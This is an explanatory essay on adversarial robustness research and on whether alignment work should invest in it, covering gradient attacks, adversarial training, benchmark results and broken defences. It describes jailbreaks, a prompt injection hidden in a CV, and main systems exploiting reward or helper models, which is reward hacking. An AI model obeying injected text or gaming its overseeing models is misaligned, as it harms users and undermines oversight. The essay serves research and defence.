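# Does the stall in adversarial robustness show that alignment should not invest in it?

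## Adversarial examples, threat models and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps behaving correctly when an attacker chooses its inputs. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers were attacking learned classifiers by 2004, but the subject took its present form in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could alter the answers of the best image classifiers at the time. Progress on defences has been slow since then. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, infer from this that alignment methods should not rely on robust models. Others go further and think the field should devote its money and people to other work.

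Szegedy and colleagues found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others too, including networks with a different design or different training data. This overlap would be unlikely if the networks' errors were independent accidents. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) interpreted it as a sign of blind spots in the training methods themselves.

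The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from LabSix, a student-run group at MIT. Its *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) shows a photograph of a tabby cat, altered so that Google's InceptionV3 classifier labels it guacamole. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini says the classifier assigns 88% confidence to the right answer on the original photograph and 99% to guacamole on the altered one, which looks the same to a person. At first, rotating the altered picture slightly brought the correct label back. The students then searched for alterations that still work after rotation, blur and zoom, and 3D-printed a turtle that the same classifier labels a rifle from every viewpoint.

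### How an attack follows the gradient

A neural network computes its output from the input and a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a loss function measures how far each output is from the right one. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts each parameter to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same method, as Carlini put it: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." The attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input image, and changes each pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

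The attacker also works under a limit, because without one anyone could fool a classifier by swapping in a different picture. On the standard benchmark, each pixel value can usually change by at most 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Researchers call a change within such a limit a norm-bounded perturbation and write this limit as ℓ∞, 8/255. The simplest attack, from Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every value by the full allowance in one step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take many small steps and bring the image back inside the limit after each one.

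A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a positive score means "cat", every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the image scores +0.8. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by 0.96, to −0.16, so the classifier no longer labels the image "cat".

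In general, the attacker can move the score by ε·m·n, where ε is the allowance per value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A bigger picture has more values but the same allowance for each, so its score can move further. With the same weights, a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values and the attacker can move its score by 47. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a much larger allowance of 0.25 per value, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

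It is less clear how far this arithmetic explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported evidence against this explanation. The networks it measured were more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, although the gradient attack still works on them.

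### Average case and worst case

If the changes are random instead of chosen by an attacker, each of the 3,072 values in the small image still moves by 8/255, but a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down. Most of the changes cancel out, so the score typically moves by about 0.017. Flipping the label would take a movement about 46 times as large. A tester could try random noise on this classifier all day without seeing it fail or learning anything about the one pattern of changes that makes it fail.

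A larger random test does not remove the difference between average-case and worst-case behaviour. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so in practice the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker searches for bad inputs instead of sampling at random, so it matters little how rare they are as long as the search can reach them. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, rules out using evidence of robustness to random corruption as evidence of robustness to an attacker who adapts.

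Carlini argues in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that if a determined adversary cannot make a system misbehave, bad luck won't either. So people who expect no attacker may still want to know the worst case, for instance because they worry that a model will stumble on a way to deceive its users.

### Adversarial training

The main defence puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

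$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here the training set holds N images, xᵢ is one of them and yᵢ is its correct label. The network f has parameters θ, L is the loss, and δᵢ is the perturbation of that image, which may change no pixel value by more than ε, for example 8/255. The inner "max" is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for each image. The outer "min" is the training, which chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. In practice, the program attacks each batch of images with a few gradient steps, trains on the results, and repeats the process on the next batch with the updated network. With a ten-step attack, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to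 *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Training on random noise is no substitute for training on adversarial examples. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with their one-step method and got an error rate of 89.4%. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the rate between 86% and 90%, while training on attacked digits cut it to 17.9%. That last figure holds only against the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large one-step perturbations, the networks had no resistance to an attack with several steps.

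### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack. The best-known early results are those of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Their network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. After adversarial training, this same network's robust accuracy fell as the attacker put in more effort, from 56.1% against a one-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. *VanillaBench* (2026) still reports substantially lower clean accuracy for robust networks than for ordinary networks of the same architecture.

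All these figures assume an attacker who has a complete copy of the network. When Mądry and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separate, ordinarily trained copy and carried them over, robust accuracy was 86.0%. A robustness figure should therefore come with a threat model, which states what attackers know, what they may change, what resources they have and what they want to achieve. Carlini and colleagues write that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or one particular label. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants it classed as harmless and gains nothing if a harmless program is classed as malicious. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the parameters and knows the defence, to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Carlini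 and colleagues recommend testing against the white-box attacker, following an old principle of cryptography that a design should be safe even when the enemy knows it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, points out that success rates under different threat models are not comparable.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under every allowed perturbation. There are too many perturbations to check, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause errors on images where this one failed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard meant to make this bound tight and to measure every defence the same way. It uses AutoAttack,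 which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still labels correctly after the earlier ones. Three of the four use gradients and the last needs only the model's outputs. The leaderboard excludes some kinds of defence, such as classifiers with a random component, because these can make the standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

A standard set of attacks is not enough to test defences of that sort. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and constrained only by the threat model. In an example from Carlini's talk, a defence from a leading security conference had 92% clean accuracy, and its accuracy rose under its designers' own attack. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing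 one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively, and concluded that such testing cannot be automated.

A certified defence avoids this contest because it comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated bound changes the output. One method, randomized smoothing, adds heavy random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label, so a small deliberate change has little effect on the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a classifier of this type with a provable accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it can be far below the accuracy measured under the best attack; the true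 value lies between the two. The 49% also belongs to a different threat model, which limits the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to about 0.5. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 12. As Carlini and colleagues note, the proof covers only the images on which it has been run, so it gives no guarantee for new ones.

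### Language models

Much of this carries over to language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) applies the same distinctions of attacker knowledge, permitted changes and computing effort to them. Robustness is harder to measure in language models, however. An image label is right or wrong, but no formula reliably determines whether an answer contains dangerous instructions. Text is also made of discrete units, so an attacker cannot change a word by 8/255 as they could a pixel. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini acknowledged that text might be easier to defend, since a prompt has far fewer places to change than an image has pixels. He was more worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked.

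A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output its developer has forbidden. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and the models usually refuse a plain request but may answer the same request in disguise. Like the linear classifier, these models behave well on ordinary inputs but fail on others that a determined user can find. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across nearly all forbidden requests in a domain, so an attacker who finds it does not have to search again for each question.

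In a prompt injection, an attacker, who need not be the user, hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve it for interview. Programmers can close a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands strictly separate from data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, which is why David C doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate the problem.

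Adversarial images still fool commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available image models to compute perturbations, then sent the altered images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used techniques about a decade old and made hundreds of attempts to get the systems to mistake one person for another or let prohibited images through. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. The attacks make a model misread the image without a jailbreak or an injected instruction. Because the model is still following its rules, training it to refuse more requests does not help.

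In alignment research, the target of an attack can also be a helper model, which developers use to train, judge or check another model. One example is a reward model, which scores a system's answers during training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes helpers from the main system, which acts in the world, and observes that most alignment proposals rely on helpers. A helper can come under attack without a human attacker, because training pushes the main system towards whatever the helper scores highly. This can lead the main system to produce outputs that score well only because the helper is wrong about them.

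## The argument from slow progress, premise by premise

The fullest statement of the argument is *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the FAR.AI post that separates helper models from the main system. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, and colleagues published it in March 2023. In their view, if a main system can exploit its helpers, researchers can either make the helpers more robust or develop fault-tolerant alignment, which means alignment methods designed to work even though the models in them remain exploitable. They compared the choice to one in computer security, where engineers can fix the holes in a program or restrict what the program may do, so that a hole causes less damage.

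They judged both options by neglectedness (how few people already work on a problem) and tractability (how far more work would get). They rated robustness low on neglectedness, because many machine learning researchers already study it, and low to medium on tractability, because those researchers had made only modest progress. They considered fault-tolerant alignment highly neglected and "plausibly tractable", though they said it still needed work before anyone could be confident in it.

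In the post, Gleave and colleagues also estimated a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. They counted it as solved if attackers cannot in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which they intended as a low bar. A system would pass even if its trading partners could always trick it into handing over 10% more than it should.

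They hoped an early solution would come from a sudden insight, or from gradual gains as AI systems become more capable. They thought a later solution was more likely because much of the world economy would by then depend on vulnerable systems, which would attract far more money to the problem, and because AI could do some of the research. But better machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that people are not robust either: some cult members have lost their possessions, their liberty and even their lives, although humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them.

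Carlini brought a similar message to alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, which *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, the organisers' report of the event, dates to 21 July 2024. He introduced himself as probably one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment, and offered the history of his own field as a warning. Its researchers, he said, had written more than nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He advised his listeners not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, because they were "going to lose" if they did. He meant a problem that they could solve only by solving adversarial examples and something else.

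Alex Ray, who works on aligning language models, makes a narrower criticism in a series of short notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Ray argues against adversarial training as a path to aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). Ray remembers whole rooms of research posters on norm-bounded perturbations, almost all of which included a false promise that the work would help AI safety. Most of Ray's objections do not depend on that history. Ray argues that adversarial training removes the errors researchers can find and leaves the ones they can't. It may also add new weaknesses while it removes old ones, though Ray calls this a wild conjecture. Ray grants that training against a strong enough attacker on a wide enough range of inputs might eventually produce a model that nobody can exploit.

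In another note, Ray argues that developers cannot train a forbidden idea out of a language model, because the model can reassemble it from permitted ones. A model that can write about cutting up food with a knife already has most of what it needs to write about a stabbing. Someone who replied objected that such training is instead meant to leave the model able to think about killing people but make sure that it never tries to. Overall, Ray thinks adversarial training has some place in a broad toolkit but is not a good path to aligned AGI.

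None of these writers sets out the argument in steps. Taken together, their claims give it five premises:

1. Progress on adversarial robustness has stalled.
2. The effort behind it was large and competent.
3. The best explanation for the stall is that the problem is intractable.
4. What holds for image classifiers also holds for the systems that alignment needs.
5. Alignment strategies that need robust models will therefore fail.

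### From the stall to intractability

"Stalled" can mean that robust accuracy has stopped rising, which has to be shown with a flat trend. Carlini concluded roughly this from the leaderboard results of the four years before his talk. It can also mean that robustness is improving more slowly than AI systems' other capabilities, which has to be shown by comparing the two rates of improvement. Gleave and colleagues did not think progress had stopped, since defences had made attacks harder, but they worried that worst-case performance would keep lagging behind average performance until AI systems become powerful enough for the gap to be dangerous.

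Few people would dispute that the effort was large. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dan H, estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people have tried to build defences. It is harder to say whether the effort was competent, and some of the evidence for the stall suggests it wasn't. Carlini spent years breaking defences whose designers had not tested them properly. If many of the nine thousand papers proposed defences like these or built on them, there were far fewer serious attempts than papers.

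Gleave and colleagues also qualified this premise by noting that people concerned with existential risk had given robustness comparatively little attention, so the wider field might have neglected some of the areas that matter most for safety. One candidate is unrestricted attacks, in which the attacker can submit any input instead of a slightly altered one. They added that ten years of academic work is small compared with what companies and governments would spend once they had a lot of money at stake.

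The competence of the effort matters because the inference to intractability depends on it. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that the problem is intractable. Let q be the probability that researchers would have stalled even if it were tractable. If an intractable problem is certain to produce a stall, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the problem is intractable, given the stall, as

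$$P(\text{intractable} \mid \text{stall}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Suppose p, the probability before the stall that the problem is intractable, is 50%. If the research was good enough to have an 80% chance of solving a tractable problem, then q, the chance of a stall if the problem is tractable, is 20%, and the stall raises the probability of intractability to 83%. If researchers mostly relied on weak tests or unsuitable methods, q might be 80%, and the stall raises the probability only to 56%. These inputs are made up, but they show why two people can agree on the whole benchmark record and still disagree about how strongly it suggests intractability.

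A project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led to this kind of disagreement. Its researchers used adversarial training on a classifier meant to catch every passage of fiction in which someone gets hurt, but the classifier still missed some. Dan H called the failure "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade of failed defences, which amounts to saying that q is low. Redwood's team thought poor choices in their training process could also explain the result, so they did not think they had shown that the method cannot work.

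Another possible explanation for the stall, which Carlini gave in his talk, is that the field set itself too hard a problem, with an attacker who has complete access to the model and can change any pixel. If so, the benchmark might be close to hopeless, while ordinary research could still make progress on other robustness problems with weaker attackers. The premise would then be true of the benchmark, but it would give much less support to the next step of the argument, which extends it to alignment.

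"Intractable" also needs a time limit. The FAR.AI forecast adds up to a 65% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness eventually, so Gleave and colleagues thought the problem could probably be solved, but that a solution would probably come too late. They compared it to cryptography, where codebreakers kept beating codemakers for a very long time. The pattern continued with the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher introduced in 1975 that attackers broke in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood close study ever since, which shows that a lasting defence can follow a long run of broken ones.

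However, the comparison is only partly reassuring. Cipher designers can choose the mathematical problem an attacker has to solve, and make it harder by using a longer key. Image classifier designers have to reproduce human judgements that nobody knows how to write down, and have no equivalent of a longer key.

### From image classifiers to alignment

Carlini's advice about supersets relies on what computer scientists call a reduction. If a solution to problem A would also solve problem B, then A is at least as hard as B. Gleave and colleagues applied this reasoning to two problems that alignment researchers were working on. One was building a classifier that reliably detects injuries, like Redwood's. The other was preventing reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They expected a solution to either would give researchers a way to solve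 many other robustness problems. Because so many people had failed to solve those, they concluded that the two alignment problems must also be extremely hard.

A reduction works only if the alignment problem contains the robustness problem, and Gleave and colleagues described a case in which it might not. In their example, a reward model for a self-driving car gives +1 for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing. Because of a flaw, it also gives +3 for circling the block whenever the car sees a certain sequence of stickers on road signs. An attacker with stickers can make the car circle the block but can't get the reward model to reward a crash. On the image benchmark, by contrast, every wrong label counts as an equally bad failure. A developer who only needs to rule out crashes has an easier problem than one who needs the right answer on every input, so the stall on the harder problem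 is weak evidence about the easier one.

Other differences make the alignment problem harder. Real attackers do not have to stay within 8/255 of an ordinary photograph, and developers often have no formula for the behaviour they want to prevent. Carlini thought the differences mostly made alignment research harder, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, take the same view of research on language models. More capable systems are not automatically more robust either, as Gleave and colleagues showed when they found a way to beat a superhuman Go program. But they also listed this step as a limitation of their argument, because most of the research covers settings very different from those that matter for alignment, and the systems that worry them most do not exist yet.

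Even if the fourth premise holds, the fifth may rely on a different standard of robustness. RobustBench counts every successful attack as a failure, while FAR.AI's definition of "solved" rules out only catastrophes. A model could do badly on the benchmark and still be robust enough for a particular alignment method. Showing that the method will fail requires examining what it requires of its helpers and how much optimization pressure the main system will put on them. Gleave and colleagues did this for several popular methods and found at least some risk of exploitation in all of them.

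### Two conclusions

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The non-dependence conclusion is that alignment strategies should not depend on models being robust. The stronger, non-investment conclusion is that money and researchers should not go to making models more robust.

Alignment should not depend on solving adversarial robustness if nobody can count on a solution before transformative AI, even if the problem is soluble and not especially hard. On FAR.AI's forecast, a strategy that requires such a solution has at most a 20% chance of success, however good the rest of it is. Someone who put the chance of a solution in time at 50% would still want a strategy that did not depend on one.

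Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* applies this reasoning to a company whose customers might try to use its model to build a biological weapon. The post accepts that ten years of work on robustness have brought only slow progress and suggests other defenses. The company could leave most biology out of the main model's training data and offer a separate model to biologists who prove their identity. Several different AI monitors would check their requests, human experts would read the most suspicious ones, and the company would ban anyone it caught and report them to the police.

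No single monitor in this plan has to be very good. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous request. The chance that they miss all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. This calculation assumes that the chance of catching one request is independent of whether the others were caught. An attacker who found one trick that fooled every monitor every time would get through, as the post acknowledges, and so might one who needed only a few very good answers.

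To conclude from this that alignment should not invest in robustness, one must also assume that making models somewhat more robust without solving the problem is worth less than what the same money and people could achieve elsewhere. Redwood's example gives a reason to doubt that assumption. On the example's assumptions, if more robust monitors caught 10% of dangerous requests instead of 5%, the chance of missing all 100 requests would fall from about 0.6% to about 0.003%. That is a drop by a factor of more than 200, even though a monitor that misses 90% of attacks is still a bad one by any ordinary standard. According to the post, better robustness in individual models "would still help considerably", although the plan does not require it.

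Fault-tolerant alignment may also need some robustness. Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that even a system that gives every component as little power as possible needs a small core that its developers can trust. Using several independent helper models does not remove this need, because an input that fools one model often fools others. Partial robustness is therefore worth least if fault-tolerant methods work very well and more if they work only up to a point, and in 2023 nobody knew how well they would work.

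Gleave himself accepts non-dependence but not the full non-investment conclusion. In the discussion under the FAR.AI post, he wrote that he largely considered robustness "an intractable problem to solve", that "it's worth trying to improve it at the margin", and that he was most excited by efforts to build systems that do not need it. The post takes the same position. It lists better training methods for robustness among three promising research directions, and advises people to choose projects selectively because the area is crowded. The projects it considers underexplored include defences for large language models and training that aims only to prevent catastrophic mistakes. FAR.AI later did robustness research itself, including *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024).

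Carlini and Ray do not argue against all investment either. Carlini advised alignment researchers on which problems to choose, but he did not tell anyone to stop funding work on adversarial examples. Ray wants to keep adversarial training as one tool among many. The Redwood post suggests that most people could do more good by working on AI takeover than on misuse, but this is a judgement about which danger matters more, and it would stand even if robustness research were going well.

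Some people accept the comparison between image classifiers and alignment but draw the opposite conclusion. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes both as attempts to convey to a machine a function that exists only in human brains. In both, the machine matches people very well on average but not in the worst case. The post argues that robustness in computer vision therefore deserves serious attention. If the two problems are as alike as the argument from slow progress requires, image classifiers are an easier place to practise, because researchers can at least measure whether a defence works. The fourth premise therefore supports non-dependence but weakens the case for non-investment.

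## What the benchmark record shows

The stall is the easiest of the five premises to check, because RobustBench has measured about a hundred CIFAR-10 networks in the same way. Its leaderboard gives each network's robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is lower if someone has found a stronger attack on that network. The lower figure is the better guide, because an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. These are the highest such figures among each year's papers at the usual limit of 8/255, on the leaderboard as of April 2026. Robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under attack.

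| Year | Best known robust accuracy | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 33.4% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 34.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 28.9% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 26.3% |

The 2018 figure comes from the adversarial training method that Mądry and colleagues first published in 2017. Other researchers raised robust accuracy by about 22 points by 2020 and by about 8 more by 2024. Robust error fell from 34.1% to 26.3% between 2020 and 2024, a drop of about 23%, or a little over 6% a year. At that rate, halving the remaining error would take about eleven years. The error will probably never reach zero, because some attacked images mislead people too.

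Much of the rise after 2022 came from more and better training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The leading entries of 2023 added 50 million synthetic ones made with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The 2024 leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, measured how much such images matter. Their network had 56.9% robust accuracy against a forty-step gradient attack when trained only on the original photographs, and 73.8% when nine in ten training images were synthetic.

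*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, ranks a different 2024 network first, with 75.28% under standard AutoAttack. That score would mean robust error has fallen by about 28% since 2020, from 34.1% to 24.7%. The network adds MeanSparse, an operation that pulls a network's internal values towards their averages, to the network from Bartoldson and colleagues. An attack that takes MeanSparse into account lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% that the original network gets without MeanSparse, so the lower estimate of 23% is safer.

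Robust accuracy plateaued from 2020 to 2022, when the best result stayed within a point of 66%, but the record rose by more than seven points in the next two years. If "stalled" means that robust accuracy stopped rising, the first premise is false.

The premise is better supported if "stalled" means that robustness is improving more slowly than other abilities. According to *VanillaBench*, the best ordinary classifiers' error on ImageNet fell from 19.4% to 9.0% between 2018 and 2022. On CIFAR-10, ordinary error fell from 6.4% to 0.5% in two years. Robust error on CIFAR-10 is still about fifty times the ordinary error.

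### Results missing from the leaderboard

The yearly record ends in 2024 because nobody has added a newer network to the leaderboard. A 2024 copy, which Carlini used as a test question for language models, has 95 rows. The April 2026 version has 99, and all four additions come from papers published in 2024. Without newer entries, the leaderboard would stay flat even if researchers had made progress since then.

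At a 2025 conference, Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy. That robust accuracy would lead the table by more than a percentage point and bring the reduction in robust error since 2020 to about 27%. Their network is a vision transformer, which applies the design behind most language models to images.

Wu and colleagues' figure comes from AutoAttack alone, like the MeanSparse score that later fell. However, they used standard adversarial training and added no component that might confuse an attack. Stronger attacks on such networks have found very little that AutoAttack missed, and the corrections to their scores on RobustBench are all 0.13 points or less.

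The highest recent claim is more doubtful. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reported 76.63% in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from a network that never trained on attacked images. They built it from simulated oscillators that pull their neighbours towards agreement, so that a small disturbance in one place should die out instead of growing. They trained it first to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then to classify.

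The oscillators start in random positions, so the same image can give slightly different results each time. To attack the network, Habibi and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 random starts, which is the standard way to attack a random defence. They also computed perturbations on an ordinary network without oscillators and applied them to the oscillator network, which lowered its accuracy to 70.59%.

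An attacker with full access can also use transferred perturbations, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, below the 2023 record. These perturbations were made without any knowledge of the network, yet they worked better than an attack that used its gradients, which suggests that the gradient attack missed many weaknesses. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the score further. They also found that robustness depends on a narrow choice of settings. When they gave each oscillator four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They have no theory that predicts which settings will work.

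### Harder datasets

CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into a hundred classes. Progress on it looks more like a plateau. The best known robust accuracy on RobustBench was 36.9% in 2020 and 42.7% in 2023, and none of the 2024 entries beat that. Robust error fell by only about 9%, from 63.1% to 57.3%. Wu and colleagues reached 44.07%, less than 1.5 percentage points above the leader. Habibi and colleagues reported 50.44%, but the doubts about their CIFAR-10 result apply here too.

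On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the leaderboard instead understates the best result. *VanillaBench* gives its best score as 62.12%, for another network with MeanSparse. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published the same year that MeanSparse appeared, reported 71.0% under AutoAttack. That was 11.4 points above the previous record in its comparison. Robust error fell from about 40% to 29%, a reduction of about 28% in a single paper, which is more than the CIFAR-10 leaders managed in four years.

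Wang and colleagues achieved this by training a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short period on full-sized images and a three-step attack. They trained only against perturbations that limit the change to each pixel value, but the network also beat earlier networks trained this way by about 13 and 14 points under two other limits on perturbation size. The ImageNet leaderboard does not reflect this work.

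### The cost in clean accuracy

To measure how much clean accuracy robustness costs, *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. For the three benchmarks discussed here, the robust networks fall short by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Benchmark | All robust networks, against the best ordinary network | All robust networks, against ordinary networks of matching design | Ten most robust networks, against the best ordinary network |
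|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The comparison with matching designs is the fairest measure of how much adversarial training reduces performance, because the best ordinary networks are often of a newer or larger type. It is still approximate because, for about half of the networks, *VanillaBench* found no published score for an ordinary network of the same design and had to use a similar one.

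The averages also include many old networks, and the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has shrunk over time. On RobustBench, the network from Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy, while the one from Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.7% and 73.7%. Wu and colleagues report 95.8% clean accuracy, very close to the 96.0% that *VanillaBench* gives as typical for ordinary networks of the designs in its CIFAR-10 comparison. Clean and robust accuracy have therefore risen together on CIFAR-10, although robust networks are still well behind ordinary ones in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

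### How broken defences distorted the curve

Many early scores were much too high, usually because a defence made the gradient less useful to attackers without making the network harder to fool, which researchers call obfuscating the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attack. But changes of 8/255 can still push many values to the next level. An attacker only needs to compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there, then try the resulting changes on the complete system.

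Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, that the attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) broke seven defences from a single conference. In 2020 the developers of AutoAttack retested more than fifty defended networks. According to Talluri, robust accuracy was lower than in earlier tests in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in the same year.

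Peer reviewers missed these mistakes in the defence that Carlini broke with one character and in two others near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Those two appeared at major vision and machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and have robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%. A network with no defence scores 0.0%. Adversarial training has held up far better. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the robust accuracy reported by Mądry and colleagues only from 45.8% to 44.0%.

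A more recent case is diffusion purification. The defender adds noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove it step by step, and passes the cleaned image to a classifier. The defender hopes the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. In 2022 this method seemed to give 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, several points above anything on the leaderboard at the time.

Purification is random and involves a long chain of steps, so it is easy to get the gradient wrong. Talluri describes a 2025 paper by Kassis and colleagues, who found that earlier tests had computed the gradient incorrectly and tried too few random runs. When they corrected both mistakes, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that purify an image several times and take a majority vote. Another group independently confirmed the result. Habibi and colleagues still used 71.29% as the score to beat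 in 2026.

The same thing has happened on a smaller scale near the top of the leaderboard, where several entries add a component to someone else's adversarially trained network. One adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation, and the others use MeanSparse. All figures are robust accuracies from RobustBench.

| Addition | Dataset | Standard AutoAttack | Stronger attack | Original network alone |
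|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equation block, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on a 2024 network | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
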